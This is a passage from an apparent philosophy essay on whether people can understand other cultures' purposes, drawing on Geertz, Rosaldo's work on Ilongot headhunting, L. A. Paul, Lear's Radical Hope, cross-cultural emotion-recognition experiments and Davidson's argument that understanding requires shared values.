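The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in *From the Native's Point of View* (1974), denied that understanding requires any such inner likeness. He began with the scandal over Bronislaw Malinowski's diary. Malinowski had done more than anyone to create the image of the fieldworker who thinks and feels as the natives do, but in the diary, which his widow published after he died, he was rude about the people he lived with and often wished he were somewhere else. Geertz concluded that anthropologists must have some other way of understanding people. To find out "what the devil they think they are up to", anthropologists study the words, images and institutions through which people present themselves to one another.

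Geertz's example from Bali is the word *lek*, usually translated as "shame". He thinks it is closer to stage fright. To see why, one has to know how the Balinese identify people. They use titles, kinship terms and names for order of birth, and since there are only four birth-order names, a fifth child gets the same one as the first. Each person therefore occupies a role that others have filled before and will fill again. People try to perform this role well in public, and *lek* is the fear that their own personality will show through it.

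Geertz worked this out without imagining himself as Balinese, but his explanation succeeds because his readers know stage fright or something close to it. Someone who had never cared what an audience thought could learn the whole system of titles and still not understand what there was to fear.

Geertz's case from Java supports his view better, especially when compared with Rosaldo's. A young man's wife, who had been the centre of his life, died suddenly and inexplicably. He greeted everyone with a set smile, apologised formally for her absence and used mystical techniques to try to flatten his emotions. One had to be "smooth inside and out", he told Geertz. He had suffered much the same loss as Rosaldo but was trying to do something different with it. Rosaldo could not have worked out from his own experience what the man was doing, and might have been misled by it into looking for hidden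 rage. To understand him, Rosaldo would have had to learn that the Javanese treat inner feeling and outward conduct as separate realms, and that a refined person orders feeling by meditation and conduct by etiquette. Geertz found this idea of the self "inaccessible" but could still appreciate its force.

Geertz compares understanding other people's inner lives to grasping a proverb or seeing a joke. He may not have intended the concession, but a person can know every word of a joke, and even hear it explained, without seeing it. Rosaldo was in that position for years, though he knew what the Ilongot meant by their words and what part headhunting played in their lives. He also complained that anthropologists who look for "thick description", a phrase Geertz made famous, assume that people say most about what matters most to them, when the headhunters had said what mattered to them in one sentence.

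### Vampires, parents and anchoresses

The American philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without that kind of experience. Ismael's *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* quotes her as adding that it gives you "new abilities to imagine". Her account offers an explanation of what happened to people like Rosaldo, who in 1981 learned no new fact about the Ilongot but became able to imagine what they had told him.

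Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, uses the example of a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have done it, and they tell you it is amazing. You have only their word to go on, and you cannot learn from it what being a vampire would be like for you. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that deciding whether to have a child is similar. People usually try to decide by picturing what parenthood would be like for them, and she thinks a choice made this way is not rational, whichever way they choose.

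If Paul is right, a childless person may be unable to know what being a parent is like. But a woman who wants her first child doesn't know either. She still sees something worth pursuing in having a child, and a friend who will never have children can find out what it is. Similarly, Christine Carpenter had never lived in a sealed cell when she first wrote to the bishop of Winchester asking to be enclosed, so nobody needs to have lived in one to understand that request. Her second request is harder to understand. By the time she asked to go back, she knew what enclosure was like, and whatever drew her back may have depended on that knowledge.

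Experience therefore matters most for understanding purposes that arise from it, as the older men's raids arose from bereavement. Even then, an interpreter may know something of an experience without having had it. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that a new experience often resembles familiar ones closely enough for us to know partly what it would be like. The partial knowledge Rosaldo gained from his brother's death helped him write about the father who had lost seven children, though it had not shown him how much rage such a loss could bring.

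Having the experience can also make an interpreter less detached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that some experiences change what people want as well as what they know. Understanding the Ilongot headhunters brought Rosaldo close, for a time, to endorsing what they did. About six weeks after Michelle's death, he wrote in his journal that he wished for "the Ilongot solution", and asked how people who dropped napalm on villages could condemn it. He later said he wrote this in despair and rage.

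### "After this nothing happened"

A purpose may also become hard to understand because the way of life it belonged to has ended. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of the northern plains, told his biographer that his people lost heart when the buffalo disappeared, and that they never recovered. "After this nothing happened," he said. Yet he lived until 1932, took up farming and won prizes for it.

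In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) asks what Plenty Coups could have meant if he was stating the literal truth. His main example is the coup-stick. As the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in The New York Review of Books, a Crow warrior would plant this stick in the ground to mark a line the enemy must not cross. He then had to hold the line or die. Lear thinks the Crow honoured this act so highly because it resembled drawing a boundary, and they could not survive among hostile tribes without defending their territory.

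Once the Crow had moved to a reservation and the wars between tribes had ended, a man who pushed a stick into the ground was no longer planting a coup-stick, because he had no enemy in front of him and his line protected nothing. He could not even try and fail, because nothing he did would have counted as success. Similarly, a Venetian today could drop a ballot into an urn but could not intend to elect a doge by doing so. On Lear's reading, so much of Crow life had been preparation for hunting and fighting that when these stopped, people could no longer do anything that counted as living a Crow life. Plenty Coups still did things, but they did not form a story he could tell as Crow. The Christian Century's *What does it mean to hope?* quotes Lear as saying that there is no "importantly first-person narrative" to tell of those years.

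Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's "Radical Hope"*, complains that Lear wavers between two kinds of loss. In the first, nobody can live a way of life any more. In the second, more radical kind, the way of life becomes "retroactively unimaginable", so that even people looking back can't make sense of it. Only the second would count against the comprehensibility claim, and the Crow case doesn't show that it happened. A modern reader can see what a warrior found worth pursuing in planting a coup-stick, and Lear's own explanation helps. Plenty Coups could evidently see it too, since he would have had nothing to mourn if he had forgotten why anyone did it. Dreyfus reports Lear's remark that planting a coup-stick "lost intelligibility". That is true if it means that a Crow on the reservation could not make sense of doing it himself, but it doesn't follow that he could no longer make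 sense of his grandfather doing it. Williams's question about real options also concerns what people can do, since it asks whether they could still live by an old outlook.

Time does destroy information. If nobody had written down what Plenty Coups and other Crow elders remembered, later generations might have had only a stick in a museum. The comprehensibility claim would still hold, because a purpose can be comprehensible in principle even if no one ever understands it again.

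### How could the claim fail?

The claim now seems impossible to refute. If an interpreter fails to understand a purpose, a defender can say that he lacks the facts or the right experience or, if he has both, that he may not have tried hard enough. In *The Idea of History*, Collingwood makes it a principle to blame the interpreter. He says that a historian who finds something unintelligible "has discovered a limitation of his own mind", and that people who call a period a dark age reveal only that they cannot think as its people thought. This is good advice for historians, and Lecky might have written better about ascetics if he had followed it. But as a theory of what people can understand, it rules out any contrary evidence in advance.

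The claim is hard to test because of its form. To refute it, we would have to find a purpose that some person could not understand given any body of information, and no number of failed attempts can show that. Similarly, trying a hundred keys in one lock wouldn't disprove the claim that every lock has a key somewhere. Successful attempts to understand purposes can't prove the original claim either, because there are always other purposes to test.

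A testable version of the claim has to specify in advance who the interpreters are, how much they may learn and how to judge their success. For example, it could be that adults of ordinary ability can say what a people finds worthwhile in any of its purposes if they speak the language, live among the people for two years and question them freely.

To pass, an interpreter should have to do more than repeat the right words, since Rosaldo could have recited the headhunter's sentence on the day he first heard it. The interpreter should have to produce an account that the people themselves prefer to plausible rivals. Insan, for example, rejected the exchange theory, which was plausible because the Berawan of Borneo do connect headhunting with the idea that one death leads to another. Because informants can be polite or mistaken about themselves, the account should also fit what they say and sing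 when no anthropologist is asking. The interpreter should then have to apply the account to a new case, for instance by saying what the people would accept as a substitute if they could no longer act in the usual way. Some of the people's own neighbours should take the same test, since we learn little about outsiders from a purpose that baffles the neighbours too.

Dead people can't approve or reject an account of their purposes, but a historian could base one on half of someone's letters and check whether it fits the other half.

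Rosaldo would have failed this test in 1974, when he misread the father's conversion, though he was by then on his second long stay. He would probably have passed it by 1980, a year before Michelle died, because his friend had corrected him. If so, testimony was enough for him to learn what the headhunters wanted, though it took years and at least one rebuke. To find out whether bereavement adds anything the test can detect, one could give the same interviews with older Ilongot men to widowed and married readers and see which group does better on cases the interviews don't mention. Psychologists have run simpler experiments that compare asking people what they think or feel with imagining oneself in their place. If the widowed readers did no better, Rosaldo may have learned from his loss how much the men's purpose mattered to them, but nothing more about what it was.

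This version covers less than Sartre's, which includes every human being and sets no limit on what the interpreter may learn, but it could turn out to be false. If the outsiders failed after two years where the neighbours succeeded, a defender could reply that the outsiders needed a third year. That would be a new claim, and someone could test it by letting them stay another year.

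## How well do people read purposes across cultures?

Nobody has yet given outsiders two years among a people and then tested them on the people's purposes. Psychologists have run much quicker tests, but on much smaller purposes than a headhunter's or an anchoress's. In these tests, people from one culture watch or hear people from another for a few seconds and say what those people are doing or feeling. Many of the tests have a known chance level, the score that guessing would produce, so we can tell whether people do better than that.

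### Two arrowheads on a screen

*Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people can tell what someone intends just from how they move. In Berlin, pairs of German adults sat at computers in separate rooms and steered two arrowheads around an otherwise empty screen. The researchers gave each pair a purpose, such as chasing and escaping, courting, fighting or guarding a place against an invader, and left them to work out how to show it. A third person watched the arrowheads and chose the pair's purpose from six options. Each correct choice earned all three people one Deutschmark. The researchers kept the four clearest recordings of each purpose.

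Twelve other Germans watched 40-second clips from these recordings. They chose the right purpose 75 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 17 per cent. They did best on chasing (88 per cent) and worst on guarding (63 per cent), which they often mistook for play.

The researchers showed people 20-second clips of chasing, fighting, following and playing, with two possible answers for each clip, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Forty German adults scored 80 per cent. The researchers then took a laptop to a village in Amazonian Ecuador and tested 23 adult Shuar, who live by hunting and gardening. The Shuar had seen computers on visits to the city but had hardly ever used one, and many were surprised to see dots moving on the screen. They scored 79 per cent. The most common mistake in both groups was to choose "playing".

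We can't directly compare scores from tests that offer different numbers of answers. Suppose someone recognises the purpose in a fraction *k* of the clips and guesses among *n* answers in the rest. The expected score is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

A score of 75 per cent with six possible answers gives *k* = 0.70, while 79 per cent with two gives *k* = 0.58. This formula doesn't account for hunches, but it shows that the Shuar score is less impressive than it looks.

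The result is still good evidence that the German judges had not relied only on local conventions. Barrett and colleagues had worried that they might have, because the researchers had paid the players to signal clearly, and the players had grown up with the same television cartoons as the judges. The Shuar had not grown up with those cartoons, and they did equally well. The researchers call their conclusions about universality tentative because they compared only two cultures.

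The researchers also measured the arrowheads' speed, turning and direction. In earlier work, they found that simple computer rules could identify the purposes from such measurements about as accurately as adults do. A program can therefore tell a chase from a fight without any information about why people chase or fight. The Shuar surely knew why people do these things, but the experiment did not test that knowledge.

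### A mother's voice

Bryant and Barrett (2007) ran a similar test with sound in *Recognizing Intentions in Infant-Directed Speech*. They recorded English-speaking mothers forbidding something, approving, comforting or calling for attention, first as if to a baby and then as if to an adult. Shuar adults who spoke no English could tell the baby talk from the adult speech 73 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Baby Talk Is Universal*. Guessing would be right about half the time. The Shuar listeners also recognised the four intentions reliably, and more easily in baby talk.

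A listener can recognise these purposes without learning much about the speaker. The Shuar could hear that a mother was forbidding something without knowing what or why.

In that experiment, only the Shuar did the interpreting. Kersken, Zuberbühler and Gomez (2017), in *Listeners can extract meaning from non-linguistic infant vocalisations cross-culturally*, tested understanding in both directions. They recorded the wordless sounds of Scottish and Ugandan infants who were pointing something out, giving someone an object, asking for an action, protesting or asking for food. Adults in both countries matched the sounds of both groups of infants to these situations better than chance, whether or not the adults had experience with young children. Infants have had little time to learn their culture, which may be one reason foreigners can understand them.

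*Vocal communication across cultures* (Bryant, 2022) describes 1,614 recordings of speech and song from 21 societies. More than 13,000 listeners judged whether each speaker or singer was addressing an infant. They were more reliable with songs than with speech, and Bryant adds that participants in small-scale societies did not always recognise speech to infants. One possible reason is that the speakers could say what they liked, and a parent scolding a baby sounds quite different from one praising it.

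### Scowls, screams and squeals

People's purposes often depend on what they feel. Rosaldo, for instance, misunderstood the Ilongot headhunters because he did not recognise the rage in their grief. Many psychologists have thought that people everywhere can recognise a few basic emotions from the face. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, tested this with 65 Himba, semi-nomadic herders from remote villages in north-western Namibia, and 68 Americans at the Museum of Science in Boston. (They analysed the results of 54 of the Himba.)

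All participants sorted the same 36 photographs of six African Americans posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral expression. Their task was to make piles in which every person pictured felt the same emotion. Only half the participants in each country heard the names of the six categories.

Without the names, the Americans as a group separated the happy, angry, fearful and neutral faces but mixed the sad faces with the disgusted ones. The Himba tended to group smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but did not separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. The names helped the Americans separate all six categories but made less difference to the Himba, who still clearly separated only the smiling and the wide-eyed faces.

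The researchers also measured how consistently each person put faces with the same posed emotion together. The Himba averaged 49.6 per cent and the Americans 67.1 per cent. The researchers could not work out what score guessing would produce in this task, so these figures cannot be compared with the Shuar scores. They show that the two groups differed, but not how far either scored above chance.

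When the people who had sorted without names described their piles, the Himba mostly used words for actions, such as laughing or looking at something (an average of 2.4 each, against 0.8 emotion words), and the Americans mostly used words for emotions (4.5, against 0.8 action words). "Looking at something" is a reasonable answer, and it is closer to a purpose than a feeling is. The study gives good reason to doubt that Himba and Americans see the same emotions in a posed face, but it does not show that a Himba herder would fail to understand why an American was angry if someone told him what had happened.

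Bryant criticises a separate study of voices by Gendron's group. The Himba participants heard a short story, for instance about someone who meets a dangerous animal and is frightened, and then chose which of two wordless sounds went with it. They chose the intended sound reliably only when one sound was pleasant and the other unpleasant. According to Bryant, Gendron's group did not check that participants understood each story. Disa Sauter and her colleagues had done so in an earlier experiment of this kind, in which the Himba recognised several emotions in British voices. Bryant also questions how Gendron's group decided which answers were correct. The group expected people to match the dangerous animal with a scream, but someone who lives among dangerous animals may think it wiser to keep quiet.

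Bryant prefers tests in which the correct answer is a fact about the speaker. In one, English-speaking actors looked at pictures of faces and tried to express the same emotions with their voices. Shuar listeners then chose which of two faces the actor had been trying to match. They did better than chance for anger, sadness, happiness and fear.

Gendron's group later tested Americans, Chinese and Hadza from Tanzania with invented sounds for emotions that have no single-word name in their languages. For example, a high-pitched squeal stood for the overwhelming urge to squeeze something very cute. All three groups matched several of the sounds to the right stories better than chance. The researchers concluded that people can learn an emotion concept during an experiment, so earlier successes may not show that everyone already has the same concepts.

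This would undermine some of the evidence for universal emotions, but it would support the comprehensibility claim, which only requires that people can learn what they don't already know. Bryant's explanation would support that claim less. He thinks the listeners succeeded largely because the squeal sounded pleased and excited, and the story described a pleasant, exciting feeling. They could have matched the two without understanding why anyone would want to squeeze a cute thing.

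Another method shows only the movements of a body, as points of light on a dark background. *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures* describes its use with the Kreung in the highlands of Cambodia, who watched displays of Americans' movements. In one study they described in their own words what the person was expressing, and in another they chose one of five answers. Across both studies they recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride better than chance, but not love. Americans may show love in ways that have to be learned, or body movement may reveal too little of it in any culture.

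Even when people understand foreigners better than chance, they usually understand their own group better. Bryant discusses a review of 37 studies of emotion in voices, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners did best with speakers from their own culture, and their accuracy fell as cultural distance increased. Very few of the groups came from outside rich industrial societies, so we can learn little from the review about the largest distances.

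### Knowing why and caring why

People can recognise an intention and still give it little weight when judging an act. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared moral judgements in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. The study used the same method in each to measure how much a person's intentions and circumstances affected how harshly people judged a harmful act. The test had no correct answers, so it had no chance level.

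According to Medical Xpress (2016), people in all ten societies considered intentions when judging wrongdoing, but those in the two Western societies gave them more weight. In some cases, intentions made no difference. These findings count against the view that people everywhere judge wrongdoing largely by intentions, but they do not show that anyone failed to understand what the wrongdoer intended.

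*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) points out that people everywhere judge some matters only by the act and its consequences. A motorist who overstays at a parking meter gets the same fine whether he forgot the time or hoped to get away with it, even though the traffic warden can easily tell the two apart.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found a much more serious example in Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, that innocent people suffer for it, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. They understand the importance of intentions very well when they discuss other kinds of wrongdoing, and Astuti and Bloch argue that they understand it for incest too, although an outsider might conclude that they ignore intentions. Astuti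 and Bloch think people are considering both how far the couple are to blame and what such an act means for society.

In parts of the Pacific, people say outright that nobody can know what is in another person's mind. The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey collected several such cases in 2008 and called the idea "the opacity of other minds". The Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, with whom Robbins worked, say that nobody can know another person's heart, and they do not trust speech to reveal it. If the Urapmin are right, we cannot learn what people find worth pursuing even by talking freely with them.

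Pacific peoples who say this may not all mean it as a theory of knowledge. Rupert Stasch, who worked with the Korowai of Indonesian Papua, argued that among them it is often about authority. To say what someone else is thinking is to claim a right over that person, so refusing can be a way of respecting their independence. English speakers do something similar when they say "I can't speak for her" about a friend whose opinion they know well. People who refuse to speculate aloud about each other's aims still have to cooperate, which they could hardly do without some idea of what the others want.

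Rita McNamara and colleagues tested this in 2019 on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people generally avoid talking about others' thoughts. In their first study, the islanders judged harmful accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, and they put more weight on outcomes than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. In a second study, the researchers prompted some of the islanders to think about thoughts, and this group judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. The islanders could evidently take intentions into account, but did so less without a prompt.

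### Imagining or asking

Sartre wanted the interpreter to conceive another person's purpose anew in himself, which suggests that we understand a purpose by imagining ourselves in the other person's place. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested part of this idea in 25 experiments, published in 2018 as *Perspective Mistaking*. They compared participants who were told to take another person's perspective with participants who were not. The tasks included recognising emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies, and predicting which activities a husband or wife would enjoy. The chance level varied with the task, but the main comparison was between the two groups.

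Most people who heard about the tasks in advance expected perspective-taking to help. The researchers found no consistent evidence that it did, and overall it seemed to make people slightly less accurate. It made them less likely to assume that others thought as they did, but what they assumed instead was no more accurate. It also occasionally made them more confident. In the last experiment, participants who could talk to the other person before predicting that person's opinions became more accurate, but those who imagined the other's perspective did not.

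The advantage of asking is unsurprising, since someone who has just heard what another person thinks needs little insight to predict it. Imagining another's perspective did not help participants, who had no new information and could only draw on what they already believed. Rosaldo was in a similar position when he imagined why a bereaved father had become a Christian, and a friend had to correct him.

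The experiments leave open whether imagination helps once someone has the information. A man may learn by asking that his wife dreads parties and still have to imagine a room full of strangers to understand what she dreads about them. Eyal and her colleagues tested whether people could predict answers and identify feelings, not whether they could understand what another person found worth pursuing, and they did not set out to compare cultures. People might be even worse at imagining the mind of a stranger from a distant society, because they would be working from more mistaken ideas.

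### Sixty societies and an honourable thief

If people everywhere approved of the same things, an interpreter would at least have a starting point. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for such agreement in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. For each, they recorded whether the people described considered it good or bad.

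In 961 of 962 cases, the people considered the cooperative behavior good. The accounts do not mention all seven behaviors in every society, but most appeared in most societies, and about equally often in every region of the world. There was no chance level here either, because the study counted what ethnographers had already reported and did not ask anyone to infer what others were thinking.

The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a thief for stealing openly because it showed that he was strong and did not fear his victim. Most readers will see at once why people admired him and still disapprove of the theft. They may even share the admiration for fearlessness that makes the Chuukese view understandable.

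People can also approve of the same thing without understanding each other. The Ilongot and the Americans who visited them might have agreed that bravery is good, but that would not have told a visitor what an older headhunter hoped to gain from a raid. Two societies may praise obedience to elders, one because it thinks the elders are wise and the other because it thinks they are close to the ancestors. Their members would give the same answer on a questionnaire, but they could be puzzled by each other's reasons.

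The survey also covered only cooperation, so it could not show whether societies agree about contemplation, ritual purity or a good death. Someone trying to understand Christine Carpenter would need to know about these more than about how people in Surrey divided disputed land.

### Questions with the answers supplied

Most of the experiments on motion, voices and emotions offer participants a few fixed answers. This makes the results easy to score, but participants don't have to think of the right answer themselves, as they would in ordinary life, where they may never think of it. Someone who sees two dots and must choose between "chasing" and "playing" already knows that one of the two is right. If a test showed a woman in a cell and offered "praying", "hiding" and "serving a sentence", many people would pick "praying" without any idea why she wanted to spend her life doing it.

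When participants can answer freely, it is harder to tell what a failure means. Bryant reports that in the study of voices by Gendron's group, Himba participants gave answers that did not fit the task 69 per cent of the time. He takes this as a sign that they did not understand what the researchers were asking. They may have understood the recorded voices better than the task. Bryant also thinks that people unfamiliar with such research may mistake it for an intelligence test, or watch the researcher for hints about what to say.

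These experiments also give participants very little information, whereas Sartre's claim assumes they have enough. A Kreung villager who cannot recognise love in a few moving lights might recognise it easily in a story about the same couple, so the failures are weak evidence against his claim. The successes don't support it much either, because they mostly concern aims that almost everyone has had, such as catching someone or getting food. None of these studies tested whether outsiders who had been told everything they wanted to know about an ultimate purpose, such as salvation or honour, could see what the person pursuing it saw in it.

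Such a study would also be hard to score. Barrett and colleagues knew which answers were right because they had told the players what to do. Nobody assigned Christine Carpenter her purpose, so the researchers would have to understand it themselves before they could judge whether anyone else did.

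## Does understanding each other's purposes show that values are shared?

A Shuar villager can recognise a chase on a screen without thinking that chasing is good. Davidson, however, held that people could not understand each other at all unless they already had many values in common. Berlin thought that if we can understand a distant people's values, those values are more than local tastes. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who follows Kant, claimed that anyone who grasps another person's reason already feels its force.

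### Davidson's argument

Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) contains the two essays in which he made his case, *Expressing Evaluations* (1984) and *The Objectivity of Values* (1995). He uses "values" broadly, for anything from wanting a drink to thinking an act obligatory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's desires and values have a definite content only if someone else could work out what they are.
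2. An interpreter can work them out only by taking people to be largely coherent and to want, on the whole, what she would want when faced with the same things.
3. So people who understand each other already share many values.
4. Two people really disagree about a value only if they have the same thing in mind and share criteria for judging it.
5. Where they share criteria, there is an answer to the question of who is right, and any difference between them comes from ignorance or confusion.
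6. So people who knew all the relevant facts and fully understood one another would agree on their basic values, and judgements of value are true or false in much the way that factual judgements are.

Davidson had already argued that interpreters must assume a large measure of agreement in belief. In these essays he gives desire the more basic role. His interpreter starts by finding out which of two sentences a stranger would rather have true, before she knows what either of them means. Davidson borrows a theory of choice from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey to show how she could extract beliefs from such preferences. Suppose a man would be equally glad to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. He would be appalled to learn that there will be a war, but would hardly mind learning that he won't find a quarter. If we give the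 value zero to news that he already knows for certain, then in Jeffrey's theory the good news and the bad news about any sentence must balance once we weight each by its probability:

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* = 0.

Here *p* is the man's confidence that the sentence is true, and *G* and *B* are the values he puts on its being true and on its being false, respectively. It follows that *p* = −*B*/(*G* − *B*). Let *G* be 1 for both sentences. If *B* is −999 for the sentence about war, he is 99.9 per cent confident that there will be no war. If *B* is −0.001 for the sentence about the quarter, he thinks he has about one chance in a thousand of finding it. The interpreter can then look for a sentence that the man becomes more confident in whenever it rains near him, and guess that it means "It is raining".

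Davidson thinks that an interpreter has to rely on her own values as well as her own beliefs. People's desires are partly caused by the things they want, so she can identify what a stranger wants only by finding objects they both respond to and assuming that he responds much as she does. She can still disagree with him about a good deal. But Davidson argues that "finding the common ground is not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it". He calls it an illusion to suppose, as most of us do, that we first learn a foreigner's language and then use it to find out whether he shares our values.

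Suppose two people argue about whether Christine Carpenter was brave to enter her cell. To disagree, they must both be talking about her entering the cell and must mean roughly the same thing by "brave". If one also applied the word to soldiers who run away and children who hide from dogs, we would decide that he meant something else. If they share a meaning, Davidson thinks, the criteria that give the word this meaning also determine which of them is right.

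Davidson's conclusion is more modest than it may sound. He thinks agreement matters because it gives people a common standard by which one of them can be wrong, not because it makes what they agree on true. He does not claim that values exist as extra things somewhere in the world, and he points out that weights and colours aren't located anywhere either. He accepts that what is right depends on circumstances, and that we should not blame a child as we would an adult.

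Davidson even accepts that real obligations can conflict. One of his examples is a person who ought both to stay with an ailing mother and to join the resistance, a dilemma Sartre described in his 1945 lecture. Sartre told the young man who faced it that no general morality could settle the matter and that he was free to choose. Davidson thinks both obligations may be real and one course may still be objectively right. The regret the young man would feel either way does not rule this out.

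Davidson argues partly from logic. Someone may think, "I ought to visit my sick friend and I will." The word "and" joins two sentences into one that is true only if both parts are true. So "I ought to visit my sick friend" must be something that can be true. This is a fair point against philosophers who say that moral judgements only express feelings, but a relativist can accept it and add that such judgements are true only relative to a culture. Davidson needs the argument about interpretation to answer the relativist.

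### Which values must people share?

Lillehammer grants Davidson's account of the mind and asks how much it shows about values. He takes "basic" values to be those most central to making sense of someone. Values that clearly qualify include being consistent, taking all the available evidence into account, and doing what one judges best on the balance of reasons. If a man regularly believed contradictions and took steps that he thought would frustrate his own aims, we could not say what he believed or what his aims were. But these values are fairly formal. They concern how people should combine their beliefs and wants, not what to want, so a contemplative and a banker could respect them equally well.

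Davidson may have meant only that people must agree about something in order to disagree about anything. Lillehammer accepts this, but points out that communists, liberals, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice. He calls that "cold comfort" unless there is some prospect of resolving the conflict between their versions of it. If Davidson meant that informed people would also converge on what justice requires, he has to rely on the claim that they share criteria. Lillehammer gives three reasons why shared criteria might still leave such questions without a definite answer. We can try them on the question of whether it was just to make penance a condition of Christine's return to the cell.

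Suppose everyone in Shere agreed that a just penance must do the penitent good. They might still disagree about whether this one did, because judging what is good for Christine requires a view of what makes a life go well as well as plain facts. Lillehammer makes the same point about complimenting someone, which may be right only if it will do him good. Criteria can also conflict. Mercy towards Christine might seem unfair to recluses who had kept their vows, and there may be more than one reasonable way to balance mercy and fairness.

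Another difficulty arises when people apply a concept to a case nobody had considered before. The villagers might have agreed about every broken promise they had discussed and still disagree about a vow whose maker could not have known what a sealed cell was like. Their past use of the word "binding" may not settle whether it applies to hers. Davidson concedes that very difficult or unusual moral problems may have no clear answer. Lillehammer replies that difficult questions aren't always unusual. People constantly argue about abortion and income tax, and they have many criteria for deciding them.

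People may also disagree about the criteria themselves. One villager may hold that justice means treating people as they deserve, and another that it means giving them what they need. Their views overlap enough for us to say that both are talking about justice. A defender of Davidson might reply that they have two different concepts and so do not disagree. Lillehammer answers that this makes no practical difference, because the villagers still have to do something about Christine. They must therefore choose which concept to use, and that choice is itself a value judgement.

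Some factual questions also have no definite answer, such as exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. But Lillehammer thinks that definite facts extend well beyond those people must agree on to understand each other. For instance, there was a definite number of chickens in Shere in 1329, though people didn't need to agree on it to understand each other. Davidson gives no reason to expect that there are also definite facts about justice beyond those people must agree on to understand each other.

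Lillehammer accepts part of Davidson's view, that people could not disagree about all their values at once. An interpreter who could not assume that most people dislike pain and want food, rest and company would have very little to go on. But almost any particular value can be missing if enough others are in place. An anchoress gave up marriage, comfort and most company, and we can still understand her, partly because she went on needing food and sleep. So although people who understand each other must share many values, it doesn't follow that there is one substantial value they must all share.

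### Are desires like beliefs?

Other critics doubt that Davidson's argument about beliefs applies to desires. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, points out that desires play a different part in interpretation. An interpreter can learn what a man means by "The moon is full" by assuming that he is right. But a man who wants a full moon may want one on any night of the month. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires move people to change it. An interpreter therefore has to infer what the man wants from what would make his actions sensible given his beliefs.

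In Davidson's own method, too, the interpreter connects a sentence with rain by noticing when the speaker becomes confident that it is true, without considering his wishes about the weather. She can then discover that he is a farmer who longs for rain, even though she hopes it will stay dry. To find this out, she must agree with him about whether it is raining, but not about whether rain is good.

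In Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), the philosopher Pascal Engel adds that desires are less closely connected with one another than beliefs are. If a woman believes that a cloud is passing over the sun, we can safely assume she believes that opaque things block light, but if she wants an ice cream, we can't assume she wants a strawberry one or an ice cream cake. Engel also finds the appeal to shared criteria circular. People who disagree about justice disagree about the criteria too, so the claim that they will come to share criteria if they are enlightened assumes the convergence that Davidson was trying to prove.

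Robert Myers offers a defence in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, a book he wrote with Claudine Verheggen. He applies the argument to people's beliefs about what they have reason to do. If these are real beliefs, an interpreter has to find them largely true, as she does with beliefs about the weather. Myers thinks that a person's desires, taken as a whole, also respond to these beliefs. He gives the example of wanting to win at chess against credible opponents. If a desire were simply a disposition to do whatever one thinks will bring about its object, he would be at least a little inclined to win by unnerving his opponents. But he may feel no such inclination, because he wants to win only as a way of developing a skill he believes is worth having.

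Ludwig replies that competing desires can explain the chess player's choice without any independent belief about what is worth having. In the standard theory of choice, the expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the player values improving his skill at 10 and winning at 4. If he plays fairly, he thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of improving and a 50 per cent chance of winning, which gives 8 + 2 = 10. If he unnerves his opponent, he thinks the chances are 10 per cent and 90 per cent, which gives 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. He plays fairly because he cares more about skill than winning. When he says that skill is worth developing, he may simply be expressing this preference. If so, an interpreter has no reason to assume that his statement is true, though she would have one if he told her it was raining. Ludwig admits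 that some beliefs about reasons may be more than expressions of preference, in which case Myers's defence could still work.

Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, proposes a different defence. He thinks that, for Davidson, every desire contains a judgement that its object is good, just as every belief contains a judgement that something is true. To want something sweet is, in part, to hold that eating something sweet is desirable. On this reading, which Davidson's wording often supports, desires can be right or wrong. But the reading is a version of the thesis that people always see some good in what they want, so it also faces the objection about the man who smashes his favourite cup in a rage.

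Even if Myers or Hurley is right about desires, disagreements about value don't seem to threaten understanding as disagreements about rain do. If a man standing in a downpour denied a sentence we had translated as "It is raining", we would suspect that we had mistranslated it. When Lecky called the ascetic's life useless self-torture, he rejected what Hilton most admired, yet we have no trouble understanding either of them. Davidson could fairly answer that we understand their disagreement because both think suffering needs to be good for something, though they disagree about whether the ascetic's suffering was.

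Davidson's argument gives the anchoress roughly that much universality. It shows that she is one of many people who would rather not suffer for nothing, but not that contemplation is worth a life. Davidson might say that the remaining disagreement is about a fact, whether there is a God for her to know. But two people could agree about God and still give contemplation very different weight. Even if Lecky had become convinced that there was a God, he might still have thought that a woman served God better by nursing the sick than by praying in a cell.

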